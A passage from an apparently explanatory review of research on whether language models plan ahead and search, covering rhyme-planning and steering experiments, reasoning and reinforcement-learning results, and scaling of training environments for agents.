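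They also tested whether models use the information that probes find. They gave models the first sentence of a simple story and asked for a second sentence that introduced an animal. A probe could often predict the animal from the activations at the end of the prompt, scoring between 0.6 and 0.7 for Llama-3-8B on a scale where 1 is perfect. They then replaced all the activations at that position with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The story switched to the other animal less than 10 per cent of the time in every model they tested this way.

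The models might still have used information about the original animal from earlier positions, which the patch did not change. But the second condition probably fails here too, because the models wrote phrases such as "a small, curious fox", and many other animals are small and curious.

How far ahead a model's upcoming tokens can be decoded from its activations depends on what the model was trained on. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that models trained on text from an artificial grammar encode mainly the next few tokens, while models trained on a task that requires looking ahead encode much more about distant ones. This is also evidence only about what the activations contain, not about how the model uses that information.

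### Preparing for later words

Wu and colleagues came closer to measuring how much language models use planning ahead. Their myopic training gives a network no reward for preparing for later tokens. A network the size of GPT-2 had an average loss of 3.28 per token after ordinary training and 3.40 after myopic training, while a network that could see only the current token had a loss of 5.33. The myopic network therefore kept about 94 per cent of the reduction in loss that comes from seeing earlier text, so little of that reduction can be due to deliberate preparation.

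The small difference followed the pattern that preparation would produce. The myopic network predicted slightly better at the beginning of a passage, where it could use all its computation for the next token. It fell behind later in the passage, as the ordinary network began to benefit from its earlier preparation. To measure how much this preparation raised the ordinary network's loss, Wu and colleagues trained another network to predict only the next token while using the ordinary network's activations for all earlier tokens. Its loss was 3.26, so preparation raised the ordinary network's loss by about 0.02.

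Latent planning requires a later word to change the text that leads to it. A model can prepare for later output without planning in this sense. For example, the small network that stored sines for a later sum had to output the same numbers in the meantime whether it stored them or not.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

The first causal evidence for latent planning in a language model came from an experiment on rhyming poetry. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic set out to show that Claude 3.5 Haiku did not plan its rhymes, and found that it did. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. The model had to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

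Lindsey and colleagues trained a second network to break down the model's activations into *features*, patterns that each tend to respond to one recognizable thing. Features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The words before the rhyme changed too, because the comparison "like a" suits "rabbit" but not "habit".

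The researchers also added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems. The model ended the next line with the corresponding word 70 per cent of the time, usually in a sentence where it made some sense. For example, a line about moonlight that had ended with a peaceful night now ended with a green meadow.

This meets both conditions, but Maar and colleagues point out that the evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one closed model, which other researchers cannot examine. They looked for the same behaviour in 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion weights, using a much simpler method called steering. To steer a model from rhymes in "-ing" to rhymes in "-ight", they calculated

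1.5 × (average activation for "-ight" lines − average activation for "-ing" lines)

at the end of the first line, then added the result to the model's activations at that one position. After a first line that ended in "a bird's wing", Gemma2 9B had written "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With steering, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

Steering worked in every model when the researchers applied it to the last word of the first line. By itself, this is weak evidence of planning. The steering may simply make the model represent "wing" as a word that rhymes with "light", in which case even a model that did not compute the rhyme until the end of the second line would match the wrong sound.

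Maar and colleagues therefore tested whether the words in the middle of a couplet's second line lead up to the rhyme. They removed the first line and the final word of the second, then asked each model to fill in the missing word. Without the first line, the prompt no longer showed that this word should rhyme. All the models still produced a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance, and about as often for steered lines as for ordinary ones. The rhyme had evidently influenced some of the words before it.

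Steering toward a particular word worked less well. When the researchers tried to make a line end in "light" rather than "night", or the reverse, they could change the word's probability by at most 20 per cent in Gemma2 9B and 50 per cent in Gemma3 27B. These models seem to plan for a sound more than for a word, which is less specific than Haiku's plan to end a line with "rabbit".

The method also worked on questions. Steering from "an eye" toward "heart" made all 23 models write "a" more often and "an" less often. In a harder test, the researchers asked Gemma3 27B how many keys remain if there were seven and four were lost, and started its answer with "Now there". Steering toward the answer 1 made it write "is" in 93 per cent of its attempts and "1" in 58 per cent. When the researchers instead typed "is" into the prompt, the model never answered "1", so steering must have changed the number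 it was going to give and not just the verb. This was their most striking example, though, and on most prompts steering rarely changed the number.

### Writing "an" for "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen studied five sizes of Qwen-3, from 0.6 to 14 billion weights. They wrote 458 descriptions of professions and objects, such as "Someone who handles financial records is", and tested whether each model continued with the right article, "a" or "an". All the models were good at writing "a" where it belonged, which is much more common. Only the largest reliably wrote "an" when it was correct, doing so in more than 80 per cent of cases. The two smallest wrote "a" every time.

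The smaller models failed even though they could work out the answer. In a similar task about animals leaving a group, every model gave the right number when given the right verb, but the small ones did not use the number in time to choose the verb themselves and would write "there are 1 dog".

In the 14-billion-weight model, features for "accountant" activated other features that promote "an". Setting the "accountant" features to zero made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five where a model had failed made it much more likely. Boosting randomly chosen features brought no such improvement. Boosting the "accountant" features also helped the models with 4 and 8 billion weights, so these models seem to have an early form of the same mechanism. They had far fewer planning features active when they got "an" wrong than when they got it right.

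When Hanna and Ameisen held all the other features fixed, so that the planning features could act only directly on the output, the planning features had a much weaker effect. Much of their effect therefore normally passes through intermediate steps, which counts against the explanation that anything associated with "accountant" directly raises the probability of "an". In "there is 1 dog left", the verb depends on a number the model has to calculate, so this case is hard to explain in the way a sceptic might explain "an accountant", as effectively one long word to the model.

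In couplets, by contrast, Qwen-3 14B seemed to begin most second lines without much planning for how they would end, although it rhymed correctly about 60 per cent of the time. Near the end of the line, features that detect this position caused the model to attend to the first line and retrieve the sound it had to match.

Changing the features for the rhyme sound at the end of the first line made the larger models produce the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, showing forward planning. To test for backward planning, in which the planned rhyme shapes the words before it, the researchers took second lines that a model had written with and without the change, removed the last word, and had the altered model complete both. It produced the new rhyme about equally often, so the lines written with the change led up to that rhyme hardly better than those written without it.

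Hanna and Ameisen's result seems to contradict that of Maar and colleagues, who found backward planning even in models with a billion weights, but the tests differ. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place, so a model could still find a rhyme at the last moment, whatever words came before it in the second line. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so their test could detect even a slight influence of the rhyme on the middle of the second. The results are compatible if, in most of these models, the rhyme slightly influences the wording but the model doesn't depend on this influence to complete the couplet.

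Hanna and Ameisen did find some shorter plans. In a few couplets, features for a specific word, such as "night", became active in time to produce the whole phrase "in the night". When they activated such features in ordinary stories, the models sometimes wrote a phrase that suited the word, such as "a recurring dream". But even the largest model produced the word, adapted the preceding words and stayed coherent in only about 10 per cent of cases.

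### Where models keep the rhyme

A model that plans the second line at the line break should use information stored there. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested for this in Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion weights. They first trained probes to predict the rhyming word, which came about eight tokens after the break on average. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break predicted the word clearly better than one at the first word of the new line, so the information was concentrated at the break.

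On ordinary text, by contrast, a probe trained to predict the token eight places ahead did no better than guessing from overall word frequencies. This is compatible with the findings of Pochinkov and colleagues, because a model can represent the topic of the next paragraph without representing any particular word in it. But it suggests that models rarely choose a word eight tokens in advance unless a constraint such as rhyme requires it.

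Ma and Rui then used activation patching. They ran a model on a couplet whose first line ended in, for example, "fright", and replaced its activations at a single position with those from a version whose first line ended in "fear". They counted how often the second line switched to the other rhyme. The table gives results for some of the models, with every layer patched at that position.

| Model | Switched after patching the last word | Switched after patching the line break |
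|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3 27B made much use of the rhyme information at the line break. Patching only its most effective layer switched 63 per cent of the lines. The other large models also had the information there but took the rhyme from the last word itself.

Gemma-3 27B copies information about the rhyme from the last word to the line break around layer 30 of 62, and five attention heads do most of this copying. When Ma and Rui changed only what these heads copied, 57 per cent of lines switched rhyme, which is 90 per cent of the effect of patching the best layer. These figures come from five pairs of couplets with 20 attempts each, and the switching rate at the best layer ranged from 40 to 90 per cent between pairs. The difference between Gemma-3 27B and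 the other models is far too large to be explained by the small sample or this variation.

Maar and colleagues had already found the same two patterns by steering. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma3 27B and Gemma2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test. In the four couplets that Maar and colleagues examined in Gemma2 9B, two attention heads that read the rhyme from the first line accounted for 59 to 93 per cent of the steering effect.

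Ma and Rui measured only the final rhyme, so a model's use of the line break doesn't establish latent planning. A model that doesn't use the line break could still plan from a representation at the last word. However, if it can attend to that word whenever it needs a rhyme, it would gain little from selecting one early.

### A goal without a comparison

These models are goal-directed in a weak sense. A representation of later text helps determine the words that lead up to it, and when researchers change that representation, those words sometimes change too. The arithmetic neurons do less, since they only help produce the answer that comes next.

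Planning ahead is not enough to count as learned optimization, because it does not require the model to search. A model that has planned the word "accountant" can follow a simple rule and write "an" because the word begins with a vowel sound, without trying both articles and comparing the results. Longer plans could depend on similar rules, such as writing a comparison when the planned last word of a line names an animal.

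Claude's choice between "rabbit" and "habit" is the closest these experiments come to showing a model compare options. Both words rhyme with "grab it", and the model used one when the researchers suppressed the other, so it may well have represented both as candidates. But "rabbit" is also associated with "carrot", and the two associations could simply add up in its favor, as the rules for addition do when they single out 22, without the model working out what line each word would lead to. The experiment doesn't show the model developing a line for each candidate and choosing between the results. The look-ahead experiments on chess networks didn't show this either.

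One of Hanna and Ameisen's checks indicates how rigid the plans are. They forced models to continue after the wrong article, such as "a" where the planned word was "accountant". The most accurate models still wrote the planned word 30 to 40 per cent of the time, producing "a accountant". In these cases the models kept the goal of writing the planned word but did not find a grammatical way to reach it, such as "a qualified accountant".

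### Why larger models plan more

Planning increases with model size in nearly all of these experiments. The cleanest comparison comes from Wu and colleagues, who found that the gap between ordinary and myopic training grows with model size. They used the same 10 million short passages for every size, so the diversity of the text can't explain why the gap grows.

Comparisons within the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families are less controlled, because developers may train the different sizes on different amounts of text, but they support the same conclusion. The web contains enough sentences with "an" to teach any model the rule for using it, but the smallest Qwen models did not apply that rule. Capacity therefore explains the differences between these models better than the diversity of their training data does.

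An experiment that varies only model size cannot measure the effect of the data, so these results don't show that diversity is unimportant. Varied text might be necessary for planning even if small models cannot take advantage of it. The results do, however, count against the argument that training favours search because it is compact. The pressure toward compact solutions should be strongest in small networks, yet they plan least. Small networks may be unable to implement search at all, in which case the pressure has no effect on them.

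Hanna and Ameisen think that models learn to plan only after they have used up simpler ways of reducing their loss. On this view, a model learns each kind of planning separately, depending on how common it is, how much it helps and how much capacity is left. Their results support this, since the mechanism for "an" differed from the one for couplets. Even Qwen-3 14B often failed to choose correctly between "el" and "la" in Spanish, although the task has the same form as choosing between "a" and "an". A general planning ability should have carried over more easily.

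Under teacher forcing, gradients from later tokens still reward preparation, but Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the method may also weaken the pressure to plan. If a model wrongly favours "a" before "accountant", training supplies "an" anyway, which makes "accountant" easier to predict.

Size isn't sufficient either. Llama-3 70B makes almost no use of the rhyme at the line break, while the much smaller Gemma-3 27B and Gemma2 9B both use it. Something in the design or training of the Gemma models presumably matters, but nobody has identified it.

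### Planning before instruction tuning

Many of these models were trained further after pretraining. Claude 3.5 Haiku is a finished product, and the Qwen-3 models that Hanna and Ameisen used had undergone instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. The models' planning could in principle have come from this later training.

Tests on *base models*, which have not had instruction tuning, show that planning doesn't require it. Hanna and Ameisen found that base Qwen-3 models with at least 1.7 billion weights were slightly better at writing "an" than the tuned versions. The tuned models did much better with "is" and "are", and only they used "is" reliably, although the base models also represented the right number. Hanna and Ameisen attribute the difference to the data, because descriptions of professions resemble ordinary web text, while instruction tuning puts more emphasis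 on arithmetic.

Maar and colleagues tested base and tuned versions of every model except Qwen3 32B, which had no public base version. Steering also changed the base models' rhymes, and the base versions of Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B responded to it at the line break. The tuned versions generally rhymed more consistently and showed stronger signs of planning. Pretraining therefore seems enough to produce short plans of this kind, and later training can strengthen them.

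## Search carried out in written reasoning

A language model that writes out its reasoning can search for much longer than one forward pass allows. In the number game Countdown, a player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Suppose the player must use all of 25, 30, 3 and 4 to reach 32. There are 3,888 ways to combine them, counting every order of operations. A model might write that 25 + 3 + 4 makes 32, reject this because it leaves out the 30, and try other combinations until it reaches (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Each failed attempt stays in the text, where later forward passes can read it.

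### A higher ceiling on run-time search

Written reasoning raises the limit that the diversity argument's toy model places on run-time search. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) considers computations in which each step needs the result of the one before. Without written reasoning, a transformer's depth limits how many such steps it can perform. If it writes *T* intermediate tokens, it can perform about *T* steps. A 60-layer network that writes 10,000 tokens can therefore perform thousands of steps instead of dozens.

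How much a transformer gains from written reasoning depends on how fast the number of reasoning tokens can grow with the length of the input. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) finds that logarithmic growth adds little. With polynomial growth, certain transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), they can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, if the number of tokens is unlimited. These proofs concern what transformers could do with suitable weights, which training may not find.

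In the toy model's example with 1,000 instances, a task that needs 60 bits was out of reach because search was limited to 20 bits. If writing raises that limit to 60 bits, the same training budget covers 60 bits of search and 6.4 bits of stored tuning, which is enough for the task. The example probably overstates the training required, because it assumes that each further bit of search takes more training than the last, while a model that can propose and check one option can do so a thousand times with the same weights.

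### Whether written search is learned optimization

A model that plays Countdown in this way meets the definition used here. The prompt supplies the objective, and the model proposes, tests and discards options. Each forward pass may apply only simple heuristics, such as "if the total is too high, subtract something". The search takes place over many passes and the text that connects them, but it is still part of the algorithm the network runs.

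However, the written search has to affect the answer. A model could settle on an answer early and then write out alternatives that have no effect on it. A researcher can test for this by changing a total in the middle of the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes, much as in activation patching.

To count as searching, the model must also choose among the candidates itself. If a researcher samples 256 answers and a separate program picks out the correct one, that program is doing the search, as it was when a program compared chess moves for the network of Ruoss and colleagues.

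### Where the habit of searching comes from

Some web text records people searching, for example when a student abandons one approach to a problem and tries another. A model that learns to continue such text has learned to write the steps of a search. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, tested how much this matters for later reinforcement learning. They looked for four behaviours in models' reasoning:

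- checking intermediate results
- backtracking from an approach that fails
- setting subgoals
- working backwards from the target

Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, two base models of similar size, both started with low scores on Countdown. After training with the same reinforcement-learning procedure, Qwen reached about 60 per cent and Llama about 30. Before training, Qwen had shown far more of all four behaviours, and its improvement coincided with a rise in checking and backtracking.

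To test whether the behaviours caused the difference, the researchers first fine-tuned Llama on examples containing them. After reinforcement learning, Llama did as well as Qwen. Examples with the right behaviours but wrong answers worked equally well. Examples of the same length filled with meaningless tokens did not help, leaving Llama at 30 to 35 per cent, so extra length alone was not enough.

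These examples all came from Countdown, so the researchers also tried more general training text. They sampled 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical web pages and found that backtracking and checking were rare even there. From one of the collections, OpenWebMath, they selected one set of documents that showed the four behaviours and another that showed almost none. A larger model rewrote both sets as questions, reasoning and answers. The researchers then continued pretraining Llama on 8.3 million tokens of one set or the other. After reinforcement learning, the version trained on the set with the four behaviours matched Qwen, while the other improved only a little.

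The comparison is convincing because both sets went through the same rewriting, although the test covered only one game and one small model. It also suggests that web text plays a different role from the one in the diversity argument. Llama had already trained on an enormous variety of text, but the improvement came from a small amount of text in which someone wrote out their search. Teacher forcing is well suited to teaching a model to imitate such text.

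### Counting the problems a model can solve

Gandhi and colleagues note that reinforcement learning can only amplify behaviours that appear in successful attempts. Researchers disagree about whether it can nevertheless produce new problem-solving ability, or only makes existing ability more reliable. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, addressed this with *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If its chance of success on one attempt is *p*, its chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is

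1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Suppose a test has two problems, and the starting model solves the first 30 per cent of the time and the second 2 per cent. Reinforcement learning then raises the first rate to 90 per cent and lowers the second to zero.

| Attempts (*k*) | Starting model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 4 | 42% | 50% |
| 16 | 64% | 50% |
| 256 | almost 100% | 50% |

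Yue and colleagues found that in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, the trained model does far better on a single attempt, but the starting model solves more problems when both get many attempts. On one mathematics test, a starting model with 32 billion weights led its trained version by about 9 percentage points when each had 128 attempts per problem. In another experiment, training raised the single-attempt score on the training problems from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent but lowered the share solved at least once in 256 attempts.

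Lucky guesses explain little of the starting model's success. The researchers read its correct answers to 25 of the hardest school mathematics problems it had solved, and found valid reasoning for 24. In a separate check of only two problems, the starting model assigned the trained model's answers about the same probability as answers it tends to write itself. Training on a stronger model's written solutions, by contrast, increased the number of problems a model could solve.

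### Replies from longer and better-aimed training

According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026), the main reply, *ProRL* (2025), argues that prolonged training lets a model solve some problems that the starting model fails even with extensive sampling. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) tested 20 models, including a later version of the ProRL model, all trained from models that already wrote long reasoning. It split each model's gain into three parts, which came from finishing within the token limit, being right more often once finished, and solving problems that the starting model had finished eight times and always got wrong.

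This last part never added more than 2.1 percentage points. Yang checked 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved and found only five solutions to be new. For the ProRL model, the whole gain on physics at its 8,000-token training limit came from finishing within the limit, though it also produced two of the five new solutions. Yang's definition is strict because it excludes any problem on which the starting model ran out of tokens even once. Counting problems that the starting model never solved but sometimes failed to finish would raise the ProRL model's figure to 6.7 points.

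Abdulsalam and colleagues found clearer evidence of new ability in an artificial task where they could check every step. They trained a small transformer on rules for rewriting strings, such as replacing "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for reducing a long string to a target letter within 256 tokens. On the two hardest levels, where applying the rules one at a time took too many tokens, the model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each before reinforcement learning. Afterward, it solved problems at these levels within 16 attempts. It had learned valid shortcuts, such as turning "bae" straight into "a".

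They repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits. At the four levels that were too long for the token limit, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 problems within 16 attempts. The starting model rarely solved any within 1,024 attempts. The trained model also used one shortcut that training had never required.

A model can also gain a new ability by getting each step right more often. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, point out that a model with a 30 per cent chance of getting each step right solves a five-step problem only 0.24 per cent of the time. With a 70 per cent chance per step, it solves the problem 17 per cent of the time, which they count as a new ability. But the original model would have a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024 attempts, so by the standard of Yue and colleagues it could already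 solve the problem.

### Why occasional success matters

Most of these results are compatible, because reinforcement learning needs some success to build on. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, show why in a common training method. It compares several attempts at the same problem and weights each one by

(reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

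with a small constant added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. If one attempt in eight succeeds, it gets a weight of about 2.6 and each failure gets about −0.4. If all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) trained three small models on two operations on strings of digits. The models learned each operation almost perfectly but solved no held-out problems that combined them. Reinforcement learning did not improve two of the models. The third improved from zero to 48 per cent, and Qu found that it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once before reinforcement learning began. When Qwen3-1.7B, one of the two models that had not improved, was first given 100 examples of combined operations, its single-attempt score was 6 per cent, and reinforcement learning raised it to 45 per cent.

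Reinforcement learning seems most useful on problems slightly beyond a model's existing range. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) pretrained small models on problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations increased the number of harder problems the models could solve at least once in 128 attempts. On problems within the original range, it improved only the single-attempt score.

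Developers can also help models solve problems that were previously too hard for them. Cai and colleagues added a few solutions from a teacher model before each of three rounds of reinforcement learning. This raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point. Some of the gain presumably came from the teacher. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) reports gains at up to 256 attempts from training on only 128 problems that the model could not solve at first, using a curriculum that works backwards from the solution.

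Some larger models also gain new ability on specialized tasks. *AuXSpec* (2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter model that writes formal specifications for programs. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 33 problems that its starting version had not solved in 256 attempts, and failed on only one that the starting version had solved.

None of these scores measures search directly. If training takes a model from backtracking in one answer out of 50 to backtracking in every answer, the model has begun to search habitually, but pass@256 may barely change. A model may also gain new ability while searching less. The shortcuts that Abdulsalam and colleagues found are stored rules that replace several steps of work. In Yang's own training run, with a limit of 12,000 tokens, reinforcement learning halved the number of words such as "wait" and "actually", which usually signal backtracking.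 A token limit can favour heuristics for the same reason as the run-time penalty in the original argument.

### Search by many runs at once

In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds in a finite time, solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours. The agents ran on one internal model, could execute code, and exchanged messages within groups. They wrote about 130 billion tokens, or roughly 13 million each. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the effort cost millions of dollars.

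The search for a proof took place at several levels. Individual agents tried out arguments, while groups explored different approaches. After nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, OpenAI's staff moved agents from other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. Staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to others. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to put the finished proof into a form a computer could check.

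People therefore did some of the selecting. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that the paper credits mathematicians and AI models working together, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that OpenAI's mathematicians directed the agents. The whole system is an optimizer, but it isn't a mesa-optimizer, because gradient descent did not produce the groups or the staff's decisions about where to send agents.

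The result shows that the model can propose and judge mathematical ideas well enough for a very large search to succeed. It doesn't show that any single forward pass compares plans, and a researcher who examined only single passes could miss the search. It also doesn't suggest that the weights contain a fixed objective. OpenAI asked some groups to prove that the fluid always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down, so the same model worked toward opposite conclusions depending on its prompt.

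## Reinforcement learning in many environments

Developers now train language models by reinforcement learning in hundreds or thousands of environments. Because an agent's actions have consequences, the diversity argument should apply more directly to these models than to models trained only on web text. But environments, like web pages, can differ in many ways without requiring different policies.

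### What counts as a new environment

*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) treats an environment as an executable set of rules. The rules determine which actions are available, how each action changes the environment, what the agent observes, and which signals it receives, such as rewards and error messages. A task adds a goal, constraints, a starting state and a test for success.

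In a simulated online shop, developers could record a thousand attempts to buy the same red mug, which Zhang and colleagues call *trajectory scaling*. Developers could also add new goals, such as returning a lamp, which is *task scaling*. Or they could build shops with different rules, such as one where goods sell out while the agent compares prices, and only this counts as *environment scaling*. Zhang and colleagues argue that agents with experience of only one set of rules tend to fail when the rules change. This is a position paper, though, and they concede that more tasks may be enough for an agent that will always work under the same rules.

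Researchers disagree about what counts as a new environment rather than a new task. EnvScaler, for example, generates new tools, databases and tasks as programs. Zhang and colleagues count it as environment scaling because the tools differ, but the survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) classes it as "scenario-level" scaling because its scenarios share one general design. *SPADE* (2026) lists a collection of 3,255 computer-terminal tasks as work on environment scaling, although the terminal presumably follows much the same rules in every task.

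To test whether an agent could notice the difference between two environments, *E* and *E*′, Zhang and colleagues define a distance:

*d*(*E*, *E*′) = sup over π in Π of *D*( *P*(*z*₁, …, *z*_H | π, *E*), *P*(*z*₁, …, *z*_H | π, *E*′) )

Each *z* records the observation, action and signal at one step, and *H* is the number of steps. Π is a set of probing policies, and *D* measures how much two probability distributions differ. The distance is the largest difference any policy in Π can produce (strictly, the least upper bound).

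Suppose *D* runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no outcome in common. A tool always works in one environment and fails at random 10 per cent of the time in another. *D* is then 0 for a policy that never calls the tool, 0.1 for a policy that calls it once, and about 0.65 (1 − 0.9¹⁰) for a policy that calls it ten times. The distance therefore depends on which policies are allowed as probes and how long they run.

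It also depends on details that may not matter to a competent agent. Take an agent that has learned to free disk space with a tool called "delete_file":

- In one new environment, the same tool has the name "remove_item". A probe that calls "delete_file" now gets an error, so the distance from the original environment is 1. But an agent that reads the list of tools can do exactly what it did before under the new name.
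- In another, "delete_file" keeps its name but moves files to a recycle bin, and the space becomes free only when the agent empties the bin. A probe that deletes a file and then checks the free space gets a different number, so the distance is again 1. Here the old procedure fails, and the agent needs an extra step.

Changing what a tool does may add to N, the effective number of tasks. Renaming it adds nothing for an agent that reads tool descriptions, but if the new name is a meaningless code with no description, the agent has to experiment to find out what the tool does.

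If the distance is zero for all possible probes, the environments don't need separate policies, because the signals include rewards. A positive distance shows only that an agent could tell the environments apart. Like the diversity measures for text, it can reflect variety that doesn't affect the best policy.

### Raising the number of environments

*Agent-World* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments in which agents use tools over many steps. The researchers built 1,978 environments, each with a database and tools for reading or changing it, for a total of 19,822 tools. One language model collected data from the web and wrote the tools. The researchers then trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion weights, first on examples from another model and then by reinforcement learning.

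The researchers compared models trained in 0, 10, 100, 500, 1,000 and 1,978 environments. The average score across four test domains rose from 18.4 per cent with no training environments to 38.5 per cent with 1,978. The largest gains came between 10 and 100 environments and between 100 and 500, with smaller gains after that.

About half of the increase came from a single domain, web search, where the score rose from 7 to 47 per cent. The score at zero environments matches that of Qwen3-8B before reinforcement learning, so part of the increase comes from having any training at all. Dong and colleagues do not report holding the number of tasks fixed as they added environments, so it is hard to separate the effect of more environments from the effect of more training.

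Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern on a much smaller scale in *ENVFACTORY*. They trained models in 50, 75 or 85 environments and saw a larger gain from 50 to 75 than from 75 to 85. They suggest that the later environments may repeat the tool logic of earlier ones. But this is weak evidence of diminishing returns, because the first step added 25 environments and the second only ten. Even if every environment helped equally, the second gain would be only 40 per cent of the first.

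Their comparison with two other collections is more informative. The scores below are averages over several tests of tool use.

| Training collection | Environments | Tasks | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 24.1 | 29.2 |
| EnvFactory | 85 | 2,575 | 30.8 | 33.4 |
| EnvScaler | 191 | 11,572 | 29.6 | 32.7 |
| Agent World Model | 526 | 3,315 | 25.5 | 28.7 |

The collection with the most environments produced the smallest gain for the 4-billion-weight model and a slight loss for the larger one. The collections differ in quality and training method, and EnvFactory's own developers made the comparison. Still, the number of environments predicts little about the gain from training when the environments come from different sources.

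Other work found no sign of a plateau. In *GUI-GENESIS* (2026), agents that operate apps through their screens improved steadily as the number of training environments rose from 240 to 969. But the 149 test environments were also synthetic, so the agents may have been getting better at a particular style of generated app.

Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) built 400 environments by hand for *RLVE*. Each generates unlimited problems of one type, such as sorting a list, solving a Sudoku or finding a path that visits every point in a graph exactly once. The model gives a single answer and a program checks it, so the tasks are not closed-loop control. When the model solves at least 90 per cent of an environment's hardest current problems, that environment starts to generate harder ones.

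Training in all 400 environments raised a 1.5-billion-weight model's average score on six reasoning tests by 3.37 points. The model had already had so much reinforcement learning that continuing its original training added only 0.49 points, even with more than three times as much computation. In separate experiments, adding training environments consistently improved performance on 50 environments held back for testing.

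RLVE resembles the conditions in which small transformers learned to search more closely than the tool-use collections do. Sudokus and path problems are hard to solve by shortcuts, one method of trying options and checking them works for many such problems, and training starts with easy versions. Zeng and colleagues suggest that working through problems by hand could teach a model to backtrack and check its work. But many of the 400 environments, such as sorting, need no search, and the overall scores combine the two groups.

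### Dividing a fixed amount of training

A better test of diversity keeps the amount of training data the same and changes only how it is divided among types of problem. Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with 20,000 programming problems in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*. One version of Qwen3-8B trained only on problems where it had to write a program matching given inputs and outputs. Another trained on 5,000 of these and 5,000 of each of three other types, where it had to give a program's output, an input that would produce a given output, or an input that would make a program fail a test.

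The model trained on the mixture scored higher on mathematics, which neither version had trained on. On programming tests, it solved slightly fewer problems with one attempt but more with ten. By contrast, increasing the number of real programming problems from 25,000 to 81,000 brought little improvement.

This is good evidence that training on several types of problem can help more than training on extra problems of one type, but it doesn't show why. Finding an input that produces a given output often involves trying candidates, whereas working out a program's output only takes careful calculation. The gain might come from including problems that reward search, or simply from practising a wider range of skills.

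Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026) made a much more detailed comparison in *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*. They generated 64 apps with 10,472 tools in total, then trained 849 models on different combinations of apps, tasks and starting databases. Reinforcement learning for every combination would have taken too much compute, so they trained the models to imitate another model's successful attempts instead.

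As the amount of data grew, adding new tools and starting databases became more valuable than adding new tasks for the same tools. A formula that included the composition of the data predicted the scores of the largest training runs with an average error of 0.029 on a normalized scale, compared with 0.171 for a formula based only on the number of tasks.

New databases are surprisingly valuable given the taxonomy, which counts them as new tasks because they change only the starting state. They probably help because they make memorized sequences useless. An agent that has to order a red mug cannot reuse the product number from a previous shop, but it can learn to look up the number and then place the order. That routine works for any number of databases, so the agent becomes more reliable while N barely changes.

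Combining environments can also help. *CompoWorld* (2026) compares training on 1,000 trajectories from separate environments with training on 1,000 from composed ones, using the same number of environments. Composition raised the score on a banking test from 9.6 to 17.5 and on an automation test from 12.8 to 33.3. The models again learned by imitation. The composed tasks were also more complex as well as more varied, so variety may not explain all of the gain.

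### Varying the software around the model

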